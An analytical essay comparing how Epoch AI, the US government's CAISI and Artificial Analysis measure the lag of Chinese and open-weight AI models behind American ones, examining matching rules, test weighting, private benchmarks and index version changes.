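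The 8 points and the four months seem to conflict, given how fast the American frontier has risen. Epoch AI fitted a straight line through 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and found that scores rose 14 points a year. All 13 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A line through ten earlier record-setting models that are not reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises only 6 points a year. In an older analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out, and estimated it at 90%.

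At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise by 8 points. The 2026 study's estimate was four months, mainly because its matching rule is looser than the one-point rule in the comparison of China and the United States. Epoch gauged uncertainty at the time by repeating its fit on resampled scores. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a closed one if it was ahead in at least 5% of these refits, so a closed model that was ahead in 94% of them would still count as matched.

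Epoch AI adds that the average would be six months if the open-weight model's central score had to be strictly higher. The looser rule accounts for two months of the three-month discrepancy. The remaining month is within the uncertainty of the score gap, since a 7-point gap would equal six months at the long-run pace.

For example, on 28 May 2026, the last day of the study, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.60, and the best closed model was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.35. Under the strict rule, the lag is measured from 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out with 153.45, and is 6.3 months. That is close to the 6.6 months that a gap of 7.75 points implies at the long-run pace. If Gemini 3 Pro and its successor at the top, GPT-5.2 Pro, count as matched because they were less than three points ahead of Kimi K2.6, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026 and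 is 3.7 months.

The looser rule is reasonable because it doesn't treat a difference that may be noise as a real lead. But it resolves every doubtful case in favour of the open-weight model, so uncertainty in the scores shortens the measured lag. If Epoch reduced that uncertainty by collecting more benchmark results, the measured lag would tend to grow even though no model had changed. Four months is best read as the shortest lag that the scores plausibly allow, and six as the central estimate.

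The true lag may be longer still, both because open-weight models may be tuned to public benchmarks and because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

The Chinese lag averages seven months and the open-weight lag three, over almost the same years. Epoch nevertheless remarks that the two lags closely resemble each other, as one would expect, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One likely reason the open-weight lag is shorter is that it also counts American open-weight models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for example, scored about two points more than the best Chinese model when it came out in July 2024.

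The Chinese and open-weight lags are much more alike in 2026, when Chinese models led the open-weight field, provided the matching rules are similar. Over the period of the open-weight study, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of 6.2 months under the one-point rule. The open-weight lag under the strict rule is six months.

The faster growth since 2024 also affects comparisons over time. Just before DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, the American frontier was 10 points above the Chinese one and the lag was almost 14 months. At the end of 2025, in the same table, the gap was 8.7 points and the lag was 8.5 months. The score gap had shrunk by an eighth, but the lag had shrunk by more than a third. Most of the fall in the lag therefore came from faster American progress, which meant that each point corresponded to fewer months.

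### The lag in 2026

The seven-month average covers models released up to December 2025. The newest American models in the underlying table are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the newest Chinese one is DeepSeek-V3.2. The average therefore excludes Chinese models released in 2026, although people still quoted it that year.

Epoch AI's table, compiled from data of 1 September 2026, can be used to apply the one-point rule to newer models. Between January and August, four Chinese releases shortened the lag.

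| Chinese model | Released | ECI | The clock starts with | Lag the day before | Lag on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 7.6 months | 5.7 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 March 2026 | 149.37 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7.7 months | 4.4 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 5.9 months | 5.2 months |
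| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | 7.1 months | 4.4 months |

GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 also set Chinese records, in April, but neither came within a point of the next American leader, so the lag kept growing. The number of points by which a model beats the Chinese record is a poor guide to how much it cuts the lag. Qwen 3.6 Plus beat the previous record by only 1.2 points but cut the lag by more than three months, because it came within a point of both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Qwen3.7-Max had a larger gain of 2.6 points but cut the lag by less than one month.

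On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 still had the highest Chinese score. The lag had grown to 5.9 months, and Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind the American leader, Claude Fable 5. It had scored 1.22 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. If a shortfall of up to 1.5 points counted as a match, the lag would be measured from the release of GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April and would be 4.3 months. The ends of Kimi K3's interval, 154.74 and 159.70, correspond to lags of 6.8 and 4.3 months. This estimate is much firmer than the one for Qwen3-Max, partly because the interval is five points wide instead of 13.

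Averages from a single edition of the index compare 2025 and 2026 more fairly than single-day figures do. The next table gives these averages for both ways of choosing the date from which the lag is counted, because one fits the wording of Epoch's rule and the other Epoch's published range.

| Period | Average lag, counted from the next American leader (the rule as worded) | Average lag, counted from the release of the last American leader matched |
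|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.1 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 January to 1 September 2026 | 6.0 months | 7.3 months |

Both counts rose, one by almost two months and the other by one. These increases are smaller than the difference between the two methods, so comparing a 2025 figure from one column with a 2026 figure from the other could show almost any change. The rise is partly due to a low starting point, because DeepSeek-R1 came out just after o1 and kept the lag short in early 2025.

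The rule as worded gives an average lag of 7.2 months for 2024, when more than five months passed before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, and a much shorter one for 2025. The published seven-month average starts in 2023, so one unusually long American lead raises it considerably. It describes the history of the lag better than the lag at the end of 2025, which was over seven months in the original table and slightly under seven in the revised one.

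If Kimi K3 still held the Chinese record on 5 December 2026, the lag under Epoch's rule would have reached nine months, no matter what American developers had released since September.

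## The US government's estimates

When DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 23 April 2026, the best Chinese model was 5.1 months behind by Epoch's one-point rule and September 2026 scores. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Unlike Epoch, CAISI runs every test used in its scale and decides how much each subject counts.

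### Fitting individual tasks

CAISI uses item response theory, as Epoch does, but fits it to single tasks instead of whole benchmarks. Its formula has no slope:

probability of success = σ(*θ* − *δ*)

Here *θ* is the AI model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts well.

CAISI's formula requires knowing which tasks each model solved, so CAISI has to run the tests itself, whereas Epoch can take an overall score from a developer or a leaderboard. CAISI can therefore give every model the same agent software and budget, but it covers less than Epoch does. Its May 2026 fit used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

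CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond, a computer-security benchmark. It could still estimate V4 Pro's score on the full set, because other models' results on each challenge indicate how hard that challenge is.

Because the formula leaves out the slope, CAISI's method ranks models that attempt the same tasks exactly as an average score would. The usual way of fitting the formula makes each model's expected number of successes equal to its actual number. Expected successes rise with *θ*, so the model that solves more tasks gets the higher ability, even if the other solved harder ones. The formula does affect the estimated distances between models and comparisons between models that took different tests.

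CAISI also weights the tasks so that the largest benchmarks don't dominate. SWE-bench Verified has 489 tasks, while OTIS-AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, has 30. CAISI gives each subject area the same weight and splits it equally among the benchmarks in that area. If the weight is divided among the nine benchmarks CAISI reported for V4 Pro, one OTIS-AIME problem counts as much as eleven SWE-bench tasks.

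Fitting so many tasks to so few models is risky. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard fitting tools were built for human exams, which have more test-takers and far fewer questions. In their simulations, methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's formula is less vulnerable to this problem than versions that also estimate a slope for every task, but it still has to estimate each task's difficulty from at most 35 results.

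### Trend lines and their uncertainty

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and fits a straight line to each country's record-setting models by least squares. The horizontal distance between the lines is the trend-line lag, which avoids the sawtooth pattern of Epoch's lag. If the lines have different slopes, the lag depends on the date chosen.

From July 2026 CAISI added a confidence band around each line, as it explains in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It fitted the lines only to models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, when reasoning models reached the frontier. The band is of a type called Working–Hotelling, and its standard formula gives the distance from the line to either edge on date *t*:

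half-width = √(2*F*) × *s* × √(1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)²/*S*)

- *n* is the number of record-setting models and *s* measures how far they scatter around the line.
- *t̄* is their average release date, and *S* is the sum of the squared distances of their release dates from *t̄*.
- *F* is a number from a statistical table, chosen so that the band contains the whole true line with 95% confidence.

An ordinary 95% interval covers the line at one chosen date, so covering every date at once requires a wider band. With ten records, the multiplier √(2*F*) is 3.0, against 2.3 for a single date. If the ten are evenly spaced, the band is also nearly twice as wide at the first and last record as in the middle. Estimating the current lag means reading the lines at their recent end, where they are least certain.

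The band shows uncertainty in ability, and CAISI does not convert it into a range of months. The band's calculation also assumes that the models scatter independently around the line, but record-setting models can't be fully independent, because each has to beat the one before it.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. The weights below are calculated as if these nine were the only benchmarks. The full fit also includes older ones, which help place earlier models on the scale.

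| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
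| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 6.7% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| **Fitted ability** | | | **800** | **999** | **1260** |

On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance, and where V4 Pro has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 199 points, so Opus 4.6's odds are about three times as high.

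OTIS-AIME is the only benchmark on which the odds of the two models' scores differ by a factor of 14 or more, and the ratio there is infinite because GPT-5.5's score is perfect. The next largest ratio is about five, on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Averaging over easy and hard tasks hides part of the difference. In an invented benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, the weaker model might solve 90% of the easy ones and 2% of the hard ones, or 46% overall. A model with 14 times the odds on every task would solve 99% and 22%, or 61% overall. The odds of those two averages differ by a factor of less than two.

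CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. It also estimated a lead of roughly eight months from the trend lines. The American frontier's fitted ability had risen by about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress at that pace. Like Epoch's intervals, the margin doesn't account for how the result might change with other benchmarks.

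V4 Pro's match with GPT-5 depends heavily on the newer tests. CAISI reported GPT-5's scores on four of the nine benchmarks in a December 2025 evaluation, and V4 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on all four.

| Benchmark | GPT-5, December 2025 report | V4 Pro, May 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 91.9% | 97% |

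Testing conditions may have changed between the two reports, so the size of these differences is uncertain. But if V4 Pro was no better than GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse than GPT-5 on other tests. CAISI's May table has no column for GPT-5, so readers can't see which ones.

### How three benchmarks produce most of the gap

V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, and by no more than seven on the other six benchmarks. CTF-Archive-Diamond tests whether a model can break into practice systems, ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and PortBench involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and on all three mathematics contests.

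The three benchmarks with wide gaps carry half the weight in the table and account for almost nine tenths of the difference between V4 Pro's weighted average score and GPT-5.5's. The rows below recalculate the averages with other weights to show how much the difference depends on these three benchmarks. Rows that drop benchmarks weight the remaining domains equally.

| Benchmarks and weights | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
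|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, CAISI's weights | 63.1% | 70.7% | 83.1% |
| All nine, equal weight for each benchmark | 72.1% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| Without ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 71.1% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Without CTF-Archive-Diamond as well | 84.1% | 84.7% | 88.9% |

On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro is within a point of Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. CAISI similarly wrote that, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. The choice of tests can therefore account for most of the difference between an estimated lag of two months and one of eight.

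One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to well-known public benchmarks. The questions in PortBench and in the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public, and V4 Pro did badly on both. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small and inexpensive American model, had a similar pattern of results. It scored 73% on SWE-bench Verified and 41% on PortBench, against V4 Pro's 74% and 44%, and the two models tied at 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The pattern is therefore not unique to Chinese models. A simpler explanation for much of it is that some tests are nearly saturated, since all three models in the table scored at least 92% on every mathematics contest.

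### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek-AI's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), states that the model "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months", rather than only two. The estimate is for reasoning benchmarks, and DeepSeek gives no calculation for it. DeepSeek ranks V4 Pro above GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on those tests, and slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were four to five months old at the time, and GPT-5.4 was less than two months old, so the ranking suggests, if anything, a shorter gap than DeepSeek stated.

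DeepSeek made more modest claims about agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In its internal tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Where *DeepSeek-V4* lists scores for both V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, V4 Pro scored higher on eight benchmarks and lower on 13, including three by less than half a point. It did better on contest mathematics and worse on very long documents.

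Commentators have treated DeepSeek's three to six months as an estimate of the overall gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls it broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap "feels further". The upper end of DeepSeek's range is only about two months below CAISI's figure, a much smaller difference than that between two months and eight.

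### GLM-5.2 and the other reports

In its next overall assessment, CAISI estimated the lag at about six months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Epoch's scores also give a lag of about six months on that day, although the top-scoring Chinese model on Epoch's index was Qwen3.7-Max.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had very similar scores outside computer security, so the fall in the estimated lag from eight months to six may not reflect broad progress by Chinese developers.

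| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| PortBench | 43.8% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 75.3% |
| FrontierScience | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4% | 95.5% |
| SMT 2025 | 95.7% | 97.8% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 39.3% |

With each domain weighted equally, GLM-5.2 averaged 69.5% on these eight benchmarks, V4 Pro 67.3% and GPT-5.5 83.9%. American models took eight and a half months to advance from GPT-5, which CAISI had matched with V4 Pro, to GPT-5.5. At that pace, gaining the roughly two points that separate GLM-5.2 from V4 Pro would take little more than a month. But CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than GPT-5.

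A change in the tests probably explains part of this. The 15 benchmarks that CAISI describes using in July leave out ARC-AGI-2, and with it the abstract-reasoning domain, but add ExploitBench, in which models turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Matching a model to a single earlier one is also as imprecise here as it is with Epoch's scores. The two lags are therefore weak evidence that the gap narrowed between April and June.

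As with V4 Pro, CAISI and the developer disagreed about coding. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's results contradicted this on both a private and a public test. On PortBench, which is private, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below even the older Opus 4.6 at 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, which is public, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%.

CAISI did not express the lag in months in its earlier reports. In its December 2025 evaluation, it called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release on 6 November. GPT-5, then three months old, beat it on seven of eight benchmarks, so the lag was probably longer than three months. The gap varied widely between tests. Kimi K2 Thinking was half a point behind GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but solved 40% of the security challenges in Cybench, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On the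 eighth benchmark, SMT 2025, it beat GPT-5 by about a point.

In the second half of 2026, CAISI turned to narrower assessments. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) covers only computer security. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a September assessment of GLM-5.3 that is also limited to computer security. In early December, NIST, which now calls the centre CAISSI, listed no newer overall estimate among the centre's publications, so the government's latest overall figure predates Kimi K3.

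### The dispute over private tests

Private tests protect against models having seen the questions in training, but outsiders can't check the questions or the scoring. CAISI built PortBench itself. In May it promised a detailed description, but in July it still gave only a short one. This is less of a problem for ARC-AGI-2, which is run by the ARC Prize Foundation, independent of CAISI.

CAISI's private tests are also less secret from American companies than from Chinese ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so the questions left its servers only when it tested American models. Only the American companies therefore had an opportunity to train on the questions, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

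V4 Pro still trails Opus 4.6 by four points and GPT-5.5 by 13 when the private tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are left out of the averages above. Most of the remaining gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI developed that benchmark too, but it used public challenges from a platform run by Arizona State University, so outsiders can examine the tasks.

In response to the charge of selective testing, CAISI says it fixed its benchmarks in advance. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but its initial choice could still have favoured American models, because it already knew where DeepSeek was weak. In September 2025, CAISI had found that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones most in software engineering and computer security. CAISI's May report also includes a chart that shows the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged and omits the near ties, though the fitted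 scores include both.

CAISI also checked that it was running the models properly by reproducing developers' published scores: GPQA Diamond for V4 Pro, and both GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics exam, for GLM-5.2. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. But both tests only require the model to answer questions, so these checks are weak evidence that CAISI's agent software suits Chinese models in PortBench or CTF-Archive-Diamond, where two of the widest gaps appeared.

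Equal weights for the domains are easy to state and hard to manipulate, but the right weights depend on the reader's purpose. Someone who mainly cares about cyberattacks would give computer security more than a fifth of the weight, and someone choosing a model for scientific questions would give it less. CAISI's eight-month estimate applies to its equally weighted mix of domains.

CAISI's national interest is a reason to examine these choices closely. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called the subject "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department and is also the government's main point of contact for the American AI industry.

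CAISI's published results are less one-sided than that announcement. In the first evaluation, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It later found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models. UK AISI, the British government's testing body, agreed with CAISI in one narrow area, placing GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on short computer-security tasks.

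## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores each one from 0 to 100 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by 2.2 months on the index and GLM-5.2 by 3.4 months. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind and GLM-5.2 about six. V4 Pro's lag is shorter on the index partly because the version of the index in use that spring contained none of the three benchmarks that produced most of the gap CAISI found.

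### Tests and weights

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so the index doesn't depend on which scores developers choose to publish. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, has nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Benchmark | Weight | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Office projects with thousands of source files |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated business software |
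| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to real open-source software |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical tasks on a command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Research workflows on a command line |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, with credit for not guessing |
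| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard questions on many subjects |

In a gallery of models kept by the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Its overall score of 26.0 is the average of these four, apart from rounding.

AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style rating instead of a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A rating of 1812 counts as 66%. Part of the rating comes from other AI models, which compare two pieces of work and pick the better one. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce the risk that a judge favours its own model family. That wouldn't remove a preference shared by all three American judges.

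The index runs every model on every test, and a model loses marks for abilities it lacks. For example, 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include images. A model that can't process images gets only the text of those questions, but they still count toward its score. The ECI would instead leave out any test that a model hadn't been run on.

### Changes of version

Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them. The main changes since September 2025 are below.

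| Version | In use from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Added two agent tests, Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | Dropped MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025; added tests of office work, factual knowledge and physics; four categories of 25% |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Agents 34%, coding 24%, scientific reasoning 24%, general 18% |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Dropped GPQA Diamond; added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf |
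| 4.3 | September 2026 | Replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0 |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; revised three tests and dropped three others |

When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, it explained that GPQA Diamond was saturated and that it was giving more weight to held-out tests to prevent gaming. Since version 5.0, tests with private questions or answers have made up 60% of the index.

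Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. The pseudonymous blogger datamager (2026) points out that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 a year later, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 in between. One version change moved the published scores by about 30% on average.

The table below shows how the leading scores moved in 2026. The June figures come from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which reproduces the scores to one decimal place. The October figures come from Artificial Analysis's (2026) announcement of version 5, and the December figures from 祁's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again. The Chinese entry for January is the best open-weight model.

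| Date | Version | American leader | Best Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 |
| 7 June 2026 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8, 61.4 | Qwen3.7-Max, 56.6 | 4.8 |
| 27 October 2026 | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Early December 2026 | 5.0.2 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The gap seems to have more than doubled between June and October, with most of the increase coming when Artificial Analysis changed the tests. The best open-weight model was three points behind on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5.0. Four new or revised tests, which carry half the total weight, account for almost all of the 12-point gap.

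| Benchmark | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap, in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to Kimi K3, did well elsewhere and had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

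Removing easy problems from a test can widen the gap between two models' scores even if their answers stay the same. The hard subset of CritPt consists of the 40 problems left after Artificial Analysis removed 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 both solve those 30 every time, the gap between them is 16 percentage points on the 40 problems but only nine on all 70.

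Version 5 also widens the gap between effort settings of the same model. Moving from the lowest setting to the highest raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 20 points on version 4.3 and by 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain doubled from 10 points to 20. If the whole scale had stretched by that much, a three-point gap would have become four to six points. The gap grew to 12, which suggests that Kimi K3.1 Pro really is weaker on the new tests than on the old ones. 祁 thinks the new version may have exposed differences that the older benchmarks missed.

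Artificial Analysis stated these gaps in points, not months. Alongside version 5, it launched a separate Progress Index that puts models from different years on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this index to measure lags in days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, because it matched Claude Fable 5.1. It was 93 days behind on 3 December, when its score was 337 and Fable 5.2 held the American record of 368.

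Raschka puts the lag for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, at 130 days, or about 4.3 months. Epoch's scores give the same lag if it is measured from the release of o1-mini.

The measured 93 days also show how badly a trend on this index can extrapolate. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a line to the shrinking lag of open models on the Intelligence Index and extended it about six months ahead. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

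### Weighted averages and fitted scales

The ECI and the Intelligence Index treat the same test results differently. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two invented tests, Easy and Hard, with difficulties of 130 and 160 on the ECI scale and a slope of 0.1 each. Epoch's formula gives the expected scores of five models spaced ten ECI points apart.

| Capability | Easy | Hard | Average | Logit of the average |
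|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 88% | 27% | 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 160 | 95% | 50% | 72.6% | 0.98 |
| 170 | 98% | 73% | 85.7% | 1.79 |
| 180 | 99% | 88% | 93.7% | 2.70 |
| 190 | 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 3.67 |

The average rises by 15 points from the first model to the second, but by only 4 from the fourth to the fifth. If the American frontier were always 10 ECI points ahead and both countries gained 10 points a year, the lag would stay at 12 months. But the gap on the average would shrink from 15 points to 4, and Chinese models would appear to be catching up.

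A percentage point also counts the same in the average whichever test it comes from and whatever the starting score. Raising an Easy score from 88% to 93% adds 2.5 points to the average, and so does raising a Hard score from 27% to 32%. On the fitted curves, the first gain corresponds to about six points of capability and the second to a little over two. But the ECI fit gives scores near the ceiling less influence, because a lucky answer or two there can look like a large gain in capability.

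Artificial Analysis avoids most of the crowding by adding harder tests before the total gets near 100, but this breaks the series. A fitted scale can include new tests without a break. datamager refitted Artificial Analysis's own data with item response theory and found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after GPT-5 came out. datamager also used the fit to estimate how long each test would remain useful, and found that GPQA Diamond no longer was and that Terminal-Bench 2.1 would be until about October. Artificial Analysis removed both in September.

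### Converting an index score to the ECI

The last column of the table undoes most of the crowding. It contains the logit of the average, which is the logarithm of the odds:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the index score as a fraction, so 57.5% becomes ln(0.575/0.425), or 0.30. The logit is the inverse of the S-curve in Epoch's formula. The four steps between the models are now 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, much closer to equal than 15, 13, 8 and 4. They aren't exactly equal because averaging two S-curves with different midpoints doesn't produce an S-curve of the same form.

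scaling01 used this transform in July 2026 to estimate ECI scores for models that Epoch had not yet rated. The method takes models with scores on both scales and fits a straight line:

estimated ECI = *a* + *b* × logit(index score)

The constants *a* and *b* come from the fit. A straight line fitted to the untransformed scores overestimated the weakest and strongest models and underestimated some in between. Using the logit reduced the average absolute error by 37.2%.

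The conversion gave Kimi K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The estimate was one point above the 157.3 in Epoch's September 2026 table. However, the interval spans 7.5 points, which is more than six months of American progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The conversion is therefore precise enough to place a model roughly, but not to measure a lag of a few months. It also needs a new fit for each version of the index, because otherwise the drop in scores from version 4.3 to version 5.0 would look like a loss of capability.

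### Usefulness and general ability

The critics mainly object to the choice of tests. scaling01 complains that agent tasks and short coding problems carry 58% of the weight, that people set the weights by hand, and that the index doesn't account for how difficult and informative each test is. The 58% is the sum of the agent and coding categories in version 4.1.

In version 5 the corresponding categories, knowledge work and coding, make up 50% of the index. Terminal-Bench-Science, which is in the science category, is also an agent test, and counting it with AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench brings the share of agent tests to 60%. The complaint about short problems is somewhat weaker now, because models may take up to 500 turns on an AA-Briefcase or FrontierCode task.

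The argument for the index is that it tests the things people pay AI models to do. Even scaling01 accepts that its rankings match users' experience well and calls it a measure of everyday usefulness. 祁 argues that a model's core ability is increasingly complex coding, long independent work and difficult science, rather than the number of facts it knows. Similarly, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

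As with CAISI's weights, the better measure depends on the purpose. The Intelligence Index has no category for mathematics or computer security, so it is more useful to a company choosing a model for office work or programming than to a government concerned with those two fields.

### Gaps in per cent

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound comparable across tests. Stanford's 2.7% for early 2026 is a gap of 39 points on a rating of about 1,450 from a voting website. On the website's chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that the American model wins about 56% of the votes, excluding ties. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the website added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted vote shares would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%.

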